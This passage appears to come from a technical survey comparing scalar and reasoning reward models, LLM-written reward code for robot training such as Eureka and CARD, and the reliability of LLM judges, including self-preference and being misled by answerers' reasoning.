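In *Generative Verifiers*, the direct verifier was about as good as the scalar one or slightly better, and the reasoning verifier was clearly better than both. When picking the best of 32 solutions to college mathematics problems, the scalar verifier was right 53.0% of the time and the reasoning verifier 56.1%, using 32 rationales per solution. The reasoning verifier beat the scalar one even with a single rationale, so the gain did not come only from voting. But its training rationales drew on reference solutions, which gave it information that the scalar verifier's labels did not contain.

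Wang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same labels. The scalar model scored 76.0% on RM-Bench and 74.4% on JudgeBench, while a plain generative model scored higher even without reasoning, at 79.2% and 76.9%. GRAM-R², built on the same base model, reached 85.7% and 81.0%, but it also learned from written rationales and 1.5 million unlabelled pairs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

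In these tests, general training in reasoning improved judging less consistently than training to judge. On RM-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B scored 69.5%, a version trained to imitate long rationales from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 80.8%, and J1, which was trained to judge, scored 82.7%. On JudgeBench, where the judge had to be right with the two responses in both orders, Llama scored 48.6%, the version that imitated DeepSeek-R1 scored 46.0%, and J1 scored 60.0%. Imitating DeepSeek-R1 therefore accounts for most of the difference between Llama and J1 on RM-Bench, but none of it on JudgeBench.

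### Leaderboards and the remaining strengths of scalar models

Published comparisons mix different base models, datasets and amounts of computation. Chen and colleagues report these results for RM-R1 and two scalar reward models:

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | Scalar | 95.1% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | Scalar | 92.5% | 70.1% | 69.3% |
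| RM-R1, 32 billion, from Qwen2.5 | Reasoning | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion, from a DeepSeek-R1 imitator | Reasoning | 90.9% | 83.9% | 69.8% |

The reasoning judges lead by a wide margin on RM-Bench, mostly because of their scores in mathematics and code. The best RM-R1 scored 91.8% on mathematics and 74.1% on code, compared with previous bests of 73% and 63%. But on RewardBench, even the small Skywork model beat both versions of RM-R1.

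Reward models that reason don't always beat scalar ones on RM-Bench. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a Reward Reasoning Model with 32 billion parameters scored 73.1%, while their scalar model with 8 billion parameters scored 76.0%. On JudgeBench, the reasoning model scored higher, 75.7% to 74.4%.

These rankings also depend on who runs the test. Zhu and colleagues list the Qwen-based RM-R1 at 73.1% on RM-Bench, six points below the score its developers reported. Their table's JudgeBench score for J1 counts a judgment as correct only if J1 picks the better response in both orders, which is harder than a single comparison. The table also leaves out newer scalar models such as Skywork-Reward-V2, so CAMEL's first place does not settle whether reasoning judges are better than the best scalar ones.

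Liu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training a scalar model on the same base as DeepSeek-GRM, with nearly the same preference data.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples with filter | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

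The scalar model beat DeepSeek-GRM on both parts of PPE, even when DeepSeek-GRM used 32 filtered samples. But it picked the most harmless of several answers in RMB only 33.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% for a single run of DeepSeek-GRM. DeepSeek-GRM had also trained on about a million general instruction examples that the scalar model had not. Removing them lowered its first-stage accuracy from 68.8% to 63.3%, so they may account for part of its lead.

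The scalar model's lead on checkable answers is surprising, because reasoning should help most with checking. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of correct answers, while DeepSeek-GRM does not reason well enough to examine answers thoroughly. DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on these questions rose to 91.6% when the prompt included the correct answer, so its main weakness was working out the answer itself. A stronger base model may help, since the 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 72.9% on the same questions, above the scalar model's 66.7%.

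Most of this evidence comes from judging finished answers. Agents act over many steps, and *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes reasoning judges for them as still under-explored.

Scalar models also need much less computation to run, because they generate no text. The smaller J1 generates about 500 tokens per comparison, and the RM-R1 version built on a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 generates about 900 on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench. With 32 votes, J1 would generate about 16,000 tokens to gain 1.5 points on PPE. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this inefficiency limits large-scale use of such judges during policy training. Drawing the samples in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the computation.

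## Writing the reward as code and revising it from results

A reasoning judge generates hundreds of tokens for every comparison, but a robot simulator can need thousands of rewards at each time step because it runs many copies of the robot at once. The language model can instead write a program that computes the reward from the simulator's variables.

Even experts find it hard to predict what behaviour a reward formula will produce after training. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were sub-optimal. Later methods automate the trial and error by training a policy on the reward, showing the results to the language model and having it revise the code.

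### Templates and examples in the early systems

In the first systems, the model wrote less of the reward. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) used two prompts to turn an instruction into a reward. When a user asked for a robot dog to stand on two feet, GPT-4 first filled in a template with the height and pitch of the torso and the position of each foot. A second prompt had GPT-4 turn this description into calls to functions that people had written, such as one that rewards the dog for keeping its torso 0.7 metres high. GPT-4 only chose which functions to use and what targets and weights to set. The prompt's one example showed the format of an answer, not how to do the task.

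A planning program then worked out movements that would earn a high reward. The system solved 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which the model combined ready-made movements. However, the rewards could contain only terms that someone had already programmed.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed this limit by having GPT-4 write free-form Python. The prompt describes the robot and the objects as Python classes, with comments explaining each variable, and lists functions for calculating distances and rotations. It can also include one worked example, which a program picks from a library by finding the most similar instruction. The example clearly improved results on two of six simulated manipulation tasks from ManiSkill2. If the code crashed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again, which reduced the error rate from 10% to nearly zero.

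On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained with the generated rewards performed about as well as those trained with expert-written rewards, or better. People could also watch the trained robot and suggest changes. When a four-legged robot was trained to lie down, it learned to do so upside down, and GPT-4 corrected the reward after one sentence of feedback.

### Eureka's loop

Eureka replaces the person watching the robot with an automatic summary of the training run. It needs a fitness function, which scores the finished behaviour. For a robot arm opening a cabinet, the fitness is 1 if the drawer is open far enough and 0 otherwise. Training directly on this score is hard because an arm that moves at random scores 0 almost every time and has little to learn from. So Eureka searches for a reward that gives credit for progress, and uses the fitness function to check whether the resulting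 policy completes the task.

The loop has five steps:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that defines the robot's observations. The prompt combines this code with the task description and general advice on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards independently. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. A program trains a policy on each candidate and measures the policy's fitness.
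4. For the best candidate, the program lists the fitness and the value of each component of the reward at regular points during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the candidate, this summary and advice on interpreting it, and writes 16 revised versions.

After five iterations, Eureka returns the reward with the highest fitness. Ma and colleagues ran five such searches for each task, producing up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 candidates. One search took less than a day on eight A100 GPUs. GPT-4's weights never change, so all the improvement comes from in-context learning and selecting the best candidates. The prompt keeps only the latest reward and its summary.

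### A reward that fails, and its correction

Suppose a robot hand has to push a block to a mark half a metre away. The first reward has one term for bringing the hand to the block and one for bringing the block to the mark:

```
near_block = exp(-2 * distance(hand, block))
near_mark  = exp(-50 * distance(block, mark))
reward     = near_block + near_mark
```

Each term is 1 at zero distance and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The summary of the training run might look like this:

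```
near_block: 0.45, 0.71, 0.93, 0.98, 0.98
near_mark:  0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00
success:    0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00
```

The success rate shows only that the reward failed. The other two lines show that the hand learned to reach the block but earned nothing for moving it. The fault is the factor of 50. At half a metre, `near_mark` is e⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000000001, and pushing the block 10 centimetres closer raises it only to e⁻²⁰, which is still practically zero. The correction is a smaller factor:

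```
near_mark = exp(-5 * distance(block, mark))
```

The same push now raises the term from 0.08 to 0.14, so the policy can learn from it. To fix this kind of fault, Eureka prompts GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or remove any component whose value barely changes during training.

One of Eureka's published logs shows a different fault in a reward for a running humanoid. The speed term rose from 1 to 204 while the posture term stayed near 3.3, so posture hardly counted. GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a penalty for energy use. At the speed that gave 204 under the old formula, the new speed term would be about 2.9. The humanoid's fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

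A higher score does not prove that the code does what GPT-4 intended. In another log, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, and GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. For any speed v above 5, the penalty is:

$$e^{-10(v-5)}$$

The penalty in this formula shrinks as the object spins faster, when it should grow. It is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and 0.00005 at a speed of 6. Fitness still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, perhaps by chance, since each candidate gets only one training run. Eureka keeps whatever scores well, so it can keep a mistake like this, though anyone who reads the code can find it.

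### What the revision contributes

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot and compared its rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator and on 15 of 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, or 83% overall. To compare tasks with different units, they used a normalised score:

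$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

"Sparse" is the result of training directly on the fitness function. A score of 1 means Eureka's reward worked as well as the human one. Eureka's rewards improved on the human rewards by an average of 52%, with each task's score capped to limit the effect of outliers.

These results come from the best of five searches, each of which selected its reward by fitness. This favours Eureka, because the human rewards were not selected this way. However, the training settings suited the human rewards.

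Two experiments test parts of the loop separately. In the first, GPT-4 received only the fitness values, not the values of the reward's components. The average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on robots that have many moving parts. This fits the block example, where the fitness shows that something is wrong but not which term to change.

The second experiment tested whether revising rewards works better than generating more first attempts. Two rounds of 16 candidates, with feedback in between, produced better rewards than 32 first attempts, both in Isaac Gym and on the two-handed tasks. So GPT-4 used the feedback to improve its code, and Eureka did not depend only on choosing from many candidates.

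Revision also improved rewards that people had written. On a kettle-pouring task, training with the human-written reward gave a success rate of 11%, and training with Eureka's revision of it gave 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

None of the reported experiments omits the environment code, so they cannot show how much it contributes. Later studies provide some evidence on this and introduce more efficient search methods.

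### Checking a reward before training on it

Training a policy for every candidate uses the most compute in Eureka's loop. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARD, a method that checks each revised reward on recordings of earlier attempts before deciding whether to train a policy on it. A good reward should score successful attempts above failed ones. If the reward ranks them correctly often enough (the threshold was 80%), CARD trains a policy on it. Otherwise, CARD skips the training and sends GPT-4 feedback that the reward ranks the attempts badly.

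The check compares average rewards per step, because many environments end an episode as soon as the robot succeeds. A success that takes 20 steps at 0.8 per step earns a total of 16, while a failure that lasts 100 steps at 0.3 earns 30, so the success ranks higher only by average. However, training maximises the total, with some discount for later rewards, so a reward can pass this check and still teach the robot to delay finishing. The check also needs at least one successful recording, which may not exist for a hard task.

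CARD matched expert rewards on seven of 12 manipulation tasks and beat them on three. Sun and colleagues found that it did at least as well as Eureka on every task while using about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with Eureka's 663,000. Most of the reduction comes from asking for one reward at a time, in three requests instead of 96. CARD's code crashed 12% of the time, compared with 17% for Eureka's.

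The content of the feedback also mattered for CARD. On three tasks, results got worse when the researchers removed any one of its three kinds of feedback: the training statistics, the details of individual attempts, or the results of the ranking check. On a task where a robot unlocks a door, the first revision made no difference. After the ranking check, GPT-4 added a large reward for completing the task, and the success rate rose sharply.

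A third round of revision helped on hard tasks such as unlocking the door, but it clearly lowered performance on pressing a handle from the side and turning a tap. Sun and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 makes unnecessary changes when the reward is already good.

### Keeping the parts that work

A related weakness of Eureka is that each round starts from the best reward in the latest batch, even if an earlier batch contained a better one. A weak batch can therefore set the search back, although Eureka still returns the best reward it has found. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed this on an object-catching task, where Eureka's results fell sharply after a strong first round.

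R*, a method from 2025, recombines parts of different reward programs and uses preferences to tune their numerical settings. MLREF goes further and stores the parts separately. It keeps a pool of reward terms, each with a name and a description, and the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite them one at a time. The reward is a weighted sum of terms from the pool:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{k} w_k\, m_k(s,a)$$

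MLREF weights each term partly by the model's judgment and partly by how closely the term's value tracked the robot's performance during training. If every new version does much worse than the best result so far, MLREF goes back to the previous pool.

Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent, which searches a tree of possible rewards. All three used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about 80 training runs per task. On seven tasks that the paper groups as locomotion, the average normalised score was 3.29 for MLREF, 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka. On ten manipulation tasks, the average was 0.708 for MLREF, 0.664 for Eureka and 0.651 for RF-Agent.

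The averages make MLREF's advantage look broader than it is. MLREF came first on four of the seven locomotion tasks but only two of the ten manipulation tasks. In the task of lifting a pot with two hands, it scored 0.930 and Eureka scored 0.569. Without that task, its average lead over Eureka in manipulation would shrink from 0.044 to 0.009.

The experiment most relevant to chain-of-thought removed MLREF's written analysis. Normally, the model first analyses the task and the variables, and after each round it explains the results in writing before planning changes. Without these steps, it still received the training logs but had to revise the terms directly. Average performance on three tasks fell to 53% of the full method's, whereas removing the pool lowered it to 73%.

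| Task | Full MLREF | Without written analysis | Without the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot running | 12.47 | 9.58 | 11.51 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.313 | 0.057 | 0.085 |
| Opening a bottle | 0.987 | 0.639 | 0.988 |

The size of the drop is uncertain, because block stacking pulls the average down and its results varied widely between training runs. But performance fell on all three tasks, so the written analysis probably helped the model use the logs. This experiment tested whether the model benefits from reasoning about the feedback, whereas Eureka's tested what information the feedback should contain.

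The choice of language model mattered even more. With GPT-4o in place of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, performance fell to 41%.

### Replacing the source code with a description

Eureka needs both the simulator's source code and a fitness function, and a real robot may have neither. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, replaced the code with a written description of the system. Their method, LEARN-Opt, also has the language model write its own measures of success. Three separately generated evaluation programs each pick the best candidate reward function, and the method selects the one picked by the majority.

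They ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. The table shows how well the resulting rewards worked in new training runs with different random seeds. Lower scores are better for the first two tasks, and higher scores are better for the others.

| Task and measure | Human reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
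|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, error × 1,000 | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Hovering drone, distance from target | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged robot, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Opening a cabinet, share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On average, both methods did worse than the human reward on every task, though the best of ten runs for each method beat it on four tasks. A single run of the search is therefore likely to produce a weaker reward than the published best results suggest, at least with a small model.

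LEARN-Opt also depends on people more than its design implies. Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best of the ten runs using measures of success that they had defined themselves. The language model could write usable measures, but when LEARN-Opt was given the researchers' measures during the search, its average result improved on every task except balancing the pole. The average speed of the four-legged robot, for example, rose from 5.30 to 7.01.

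The results suggest that a clear description can replace the source code itself. They don't show that the model can do without information from the code, because the researchers drew on it when they wrote the descriptions. On the cabinet task, Eureka averaged only 0.07, which Cardenoso and Caarls attribute to a mismatch between the task and the code in its prompt.

### Code compared with direct judgment

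*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared code with other ways of getting a reward from a language model. In one, the model rated each situation from 0 to 5. In another, it chose which of two situations showed more progress, and these choices were used to train a reward model. A third method measured the similarity between a situation and a description of the goal.

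They tested the methods on web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and robot manipulation in Meta-World. Only the preferences gave useful rewards in all four. Direct ratings did almost as well on the web tasks, which are short, but much worse on NetHack. Code worked only where the environment provided suitable variables.

On Meta-World, the researchers also varied what the code-writing model knew:

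| Source of the reward | Input to the reward | Extra information | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by GPT-4o | Camera images | None | 0% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Camera images | Expert demonstrations | 79% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Robot's sensor readings | None | 5% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Robot's sensor readings | Background knowledge about functions | 76% |
| Code by Llama 3 70B | Robot's sensor readings | Background knowledge about functions | 10% |
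| Preferences by PaliGemma | Camera images | None | 72% |

The differences between 72%, 76% and 79% are within the margin of error. The rise from 5% to 76% exceeds it and is the clearest evidence that a model needs information about the environment to write a good reward. PaliGemma, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, did about as well without that information because comparing two images does not require knowing how the simulator represents a drawer.

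The comparison probably understates what code can do. It did not include Eureka's loop of training and revision, and the prompts for the web tasks and the two games did not mention a reward, asking only for code that would "help make progress towards the goal".

Models that judge behaviour directly can also lack knowledge they need. On a Meta-World task of sweeping an object into a hole, PaliGemma's preferences led to a success rate of only 15%, which improved considerably after fine-tuning on about 100 captioned images from the task. CARD did well on the same task by writing code, with access to the positions of the gripper and the object. In Wordle, changing the meaning of the colours made the model's preferences a poor guide to good play, but explaining the new rules in the prompt fixed this. A prompt can therefore supply missing knowledge to a model that judges as well as to one that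 writes code.

Code is also much faster than a judge when a simulator already measures what matters. Cardenoso and Caarls trained on 4,096 copies of the environment at once, so a judge would have had to make 4,096 judgments at every time step. Training a reward model on a judge's preferences, as Klissarov and colleagues did, avoids most of those judgments. But on NetHack, performance collapsed when they collected all the preferences before training, probably because the reward model became outdated as the policy changed.

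Outside a simulator, another system may have to estimate the variables in the reward code. When Xie and colleagues tested two of their policies on a real robot arm, they needed an image-segmentation model and a depth camera to locate the cubes.

Some qualities are hard to express in code even when every simulator variable is available. Eureka's fitness function for the humanoid measured only speed, and the fastest runner had an unnatural gait. Ma and colleagues had a person describe what was wrong after each round, and GPT-4 turned the comments into new reward terms. Most of the 20 people who compared the two runners preferred the revised one, although it was slower. The code could reward a steadier gait only after a person had noticed the problem, because no variable in the simulator would have revealed it.

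Exploration is another example. An earlier method for NetHack encouraged it by dividing the reward by the cube of the number of times the agent had already seen the same observation. Such counts are hard to define in many environments. Klissarov and colleagues matched that method's performance without a counter by showing the judge two sequences of events and asking it to prefer the less repetitive one. The agent did badly when the judge saw only single moments, because these do not show whether the agent is repeating itself.

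## Whether skill at a task predicts reliability in judging it

Developers rely on judges when code cannot compute the reward, even for some questions the judge could not answer itself. A judge can still be reliable on those questions if checking an answer takes less skill than producing one, which is true of only some tasks.

### When checking is easier than solving

Suppose the task is to find a route along existing roads that visits each of 20 towns once and returns to the start. There are about 60 quadrillion possible loops, and finding a valid one may take a long search. Checking a proposed loop takes 20 road look-ups and a count of the towns. This is why the small model that Razin and colleagues trained could recognise valid loops almost perfectly without being able to write one.

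A short factual answer gives the judge nothing comparable to check. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked when Toyota first came to the United States and answered 1958, while the reference answer is 1957. Nothing in "1958" reveals the mistake, so the judge has to recall the date, which amounts to answering the question.

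Most answers fall between these cases. A judge can redo each step of a mathematical solution. But if the solution overlooks a case, every line may still be correct, and the judge has to understand the problem well enough to notice the omission. Approving a solution also takes more work than rejecting it, because a single error is enough to reject it.

### The same models as solvers and as judges

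Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the idea that a model that answers a question inconsistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. To test whether solving and judging are linked, they compared four models' accuracy when answering the benchmark's questions directly with their accuracy as judges. Each cell gives the percentage for solving, then for judging.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
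|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7, 50.7 | 53.1, 54.1 | 58.9, 75.0 | 73.8, 59.5 | 54.6, 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0, 62.3 | 62.2, 66.3 | 60.7, 66.1 | 88.1, 64.3 | 64.6, 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1, 55.8 | 63.3, 54.1 | 67.9, 69.6 | 66.7, 50.0 | 57.7, 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1, 49.4 | 42.9, 42.9 | 37.5, 64.3 | 64.3, 26.2 | 40.3, 47.1 |

(Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics appear here in the opposite order from the paper, because only this order matches whole numbers of questions.)

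The four models finish in the same order in both roles, and three of them have almost the same overall score for solving and judging. This does not make the two tasks equally hard, because a judge can guess between two answers. Suppose a judge is right whenever it can solve the question, a share k of the time, and otherwise tosses a coin for each order of the answers. It has to be right in both orders, so its expected accuracy is:

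$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions, so it should have judged about 66% of the pairs correctly. It judged only 56.6% correctly, and the other three models also fell 8 to 11 points short of this estimate. The overall scores could mean that the models misjudged pairs for some questions they could solve, or that they did worse than chance on the rest, either by reaching the same wrong answer as one of the responses or by always choosing the same position.

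Solving and judging accuracy differ much more within categories than in the totals. The four models averaged 56% at solving and 69% at judging in mathematics, but 73% at solving and 50% at judging in coding. Tan and colleagues conclude that errors in mathematics are easier to spot than errors in code. This is probably because a faulty calculation is visible on the page, while a program that looks right can still fail on an unusual input. To catch that failure, the judge has to think of the input and work out what the program would do with it. There are only 42 coding pairs, but every model scored higher at solving than at judging in that category.

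Judges that reason at length have less of this weakness. OpenAI's o3-mini judged all 42 coding pairs correctly at its highest reasoning effort. Its accuracy on the whole benchmark rose from 70.6% at low effort to 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high.

Another experiment tests the link question by question. Tan and colleagues built 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to questions that Claude got right only some of the time. Claude's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on the original pairs, which came from GPT-4o, and 44.8% on the new ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. The new pairs seem to be harder for judges in general, but they were much harder for Claude, whose inconsistent answers were the basis for choosing the questions.

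### Giving the judge a reference answer

If judges fail because they cannot solve the question, giving them the solution should help, as it did for DeepSeek-GRM on coding questions. The judge can also write its own reference answer. GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench when Tan and colleagues asked it for a verdict without an explanation, and 56.6% when they told it to answer the question first and then analyse both responses. The gain was largest in mathematics, from 66.1% to 75.0%, while accuracy in coding fell slightly. The judge's own answer can help only when it is right. The longer prompt also let the judge reason, so the reference answer may not explain the whole gain.

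Comparing an answer with a reference still takes some judgement. Under the guidelines for human annotators in *Judging the Judges* (2024), "December" is wrong if the reference is "December 20", but "December 20, in Paris" is acceptable if the added detail is correct.

Current frontier models are very good at this kind of comparison. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten judges the correct answers, and accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% across 60 combinations of model and settings. All of the judges agreed on 429 of the 600 items. The choice of model affected accuracy most, and lowering the reasoning effort did not reduce it. On JudgeBench, where o3-mini had no reference answers, lower effort reduced its score by 10 points. The tests and models differ, but these results are what one would expect if judges use the extra reasoning mostly to work out the answer.

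These scores therefore do not measure how well frontier models judge questions they cannot solve. The experiments that tested the same model as both solver and judge used models from 2024, and stronger models will solve many of the questions in those experiments. Judging becomes difficult again if the policy also improves, because its answers will then include mistakes on questions at the limit of the judge's ability.

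### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, compared solving and judging across more models. Eleven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. On comparisons where exactly one answer was correct, the models' accuracy as judges correlated with their accuracy as solvers at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in general knowledge and 0.90 in programming.

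These correlations probably overstate the link, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own. A judge that always chose its own answer would be right whenever that answer was correct. A strong solver might score 90% this way and a weak one 30%, so the correlation would be high even if neither could judge answers. JudgeBench avoids the problem by taking both answers from the same model.

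When Qwen2.5 72B, the largest judge, got a mathematics problem wrong and the other model got it right, it still preferred its own answer 86% of the time. On general knowledge questions, it did so 73% of the time. Judges that were better at solving the problems tended to make this mistake more often.

Yet when Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model's own answer was rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 comparisons and it chooses itself in all 96. If it also chooses itself in 86% of the other four, then it is correct about 96.5% of the times it chooses itself. A judge with a high average can therefore be nearly useless on the few questions it gets wrong.

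### Separating self-preference from poor judgement

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It is a bias only if the judge favours them more than their quality justifies. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that the strength of self-preference rises linearly with a model's ability to recognise its own text, which suggests that the judge responds to authorship.

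Chen and colleagues used questions with known answers, which lets them exclude cases in which the judge's own answer was better. But a judge that picks its own wrong answer may be unable to tell that the answer is wrong, and might have accepted the same mistake from any other model.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent. The difference in the judge's preference is:

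$$\Delta s = s(\text{own answer}, \text{opponent}) - s(\text{other model's answer}, \text{opponent})$$

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. If the judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.50 and another model's wrong answer 0.45, only 0.05 of its preference depends on which model wrote the answer.

Over 37,448 comparisons, this surplus was only 10.4% of the self-preference that the older method measured. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave its own wrong solutions to MATH-500 problems an average probability of 32.9%, 4.7 points less than it gave other models' wrong solutions. GPT-4 also showed no surplus on news summaries. The judges were about as uncertain about other models' wrong answers as about their own, with a correlation of 0.85 across models and datasets.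 Most of the apparent self-preference therefore came from the judges' difficulty with the questions.

Some larger models kept a clear surplus. Qwen2.5 72B's was 19.3 points on general knowledge and 20.0 points on MATH-500, although the MATH-500 figure comes from only 20 questions. This surplus could still come from a shared belief instead of authorship, since the judge's own answer contains the mistake it is most inclined to make. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacement answers with the same mistake. The results were similar but less precise, which makes a shared belief less likely to be the whole explanation.

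The evidence on whether reasoning reduces self-preference is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and that models trained to reason at length did so least often. With the added control, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not consistently reduce self-preference, which increased for Qwen models and on general knowledge. Reasoning may have helped judges find errors in general without making them less inclined to favour their own answers.

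### Judges that see the answerer's reasoning

A judge that cannot solve a question may rely on how convincing the answer looks. Many models now write out their reasoning, so developers could show it to the judge as further evidence. Tu and colleagues tested whether this helps. Their judges saw a question and an answer, with or without the reasoning behind it, and replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. The judges wrote no reasoning of their own.

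The effect was large on Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions, where Qwen3 32B answered only 35.6% of questions correctly. A Qwen3 8B judge approved 63.8% of all the answers without the reasoning and 93.6% with it, and its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. Its approval rate rose from 76% to 99% for correct answers and from 57% to 91% for wrong ones, so its verdict became much less informative.

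Stronger judges did better with some answerers but not with others. Each cell in the table gives two judge accuracies on Natural Questions, the first without the reasoning and the second with it. The last row shows the score a judge would get by rejecting every answer.

| Judge | Answers by Qwen3 8B | Answers by Qwen3 32B | Answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 58.2%, 33.2% | 54.6%, 41.2% | 75.8%, 50.6% |
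| GPT-4o | 74.0%, 74.0% | 74.6%, 72.0% | 88.0%, 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4%, 76.2% | 64.0%, 67.4% | 80.4%, 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8%, 84.0% | 73.0%, 70.4% | 90.0%, 55.8% |
| Rejecting every answer | 76.8% | 64.4% | 53.6% |

When the weakest model wrote the answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used that model's reasoning to find errors. DeepSeek-V3.1's score as a judge rose by almost 13 points, but only to about what it would get by rejecting every answer, so it may mostly have become stricter. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its reasoning misled every judge. GPT-4o approved 17% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 12% to 63%. A capable judge can therefore find errors in a weak model's explanation and still accept a strong model's explanation of a wrong answer.

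On easy questions, the same leniency can look like an improvement. Qwen3 8B answered 94% of a sample of GSM8K problems correctly. When it judged those answers, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it approved 99% of them. On a set of MATH-500 answers with equal numbers right and wrong, seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

Tu and colleagues also read some of the reasoning. When asked about the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns", Qwen3 8B placed the song on the wrong album, then gave a wrong name with a plausible story to support it. The later steps were consistent with the early mistake, and weak judges accepted the answer.

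To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, into the reasoning and left the answers unchanged. The statements had no bearing on whether the answers were right, but putting them at the beginning lowered GPT-4o's approval rate from 48.6% to 18.4% and Qwen3 8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%. They had less effect at the end of the reasoning. Replacing true statements with false ones usually lowered approval further, but adding more false ones did not do so consistently.

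These judges had to reply immediately, and reasoning first might have protected them. The wording of the prompt also matters, because "uncertain" can mean either doubt or disagreement.

### Consistency and correctness in trained reward models

Reward models trained on mathematics also respond strongly to whether a solution is internally consistent. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that estimate the probability that a solution or step is correct. They changed one part of the input at a time and measured how the reward changed. Removing the question usually changed the reward the least, and keeping only the final answer of the solution usually changed it the most.

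They then used the reward models to choose the best of several solutions. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Input to the reward model | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
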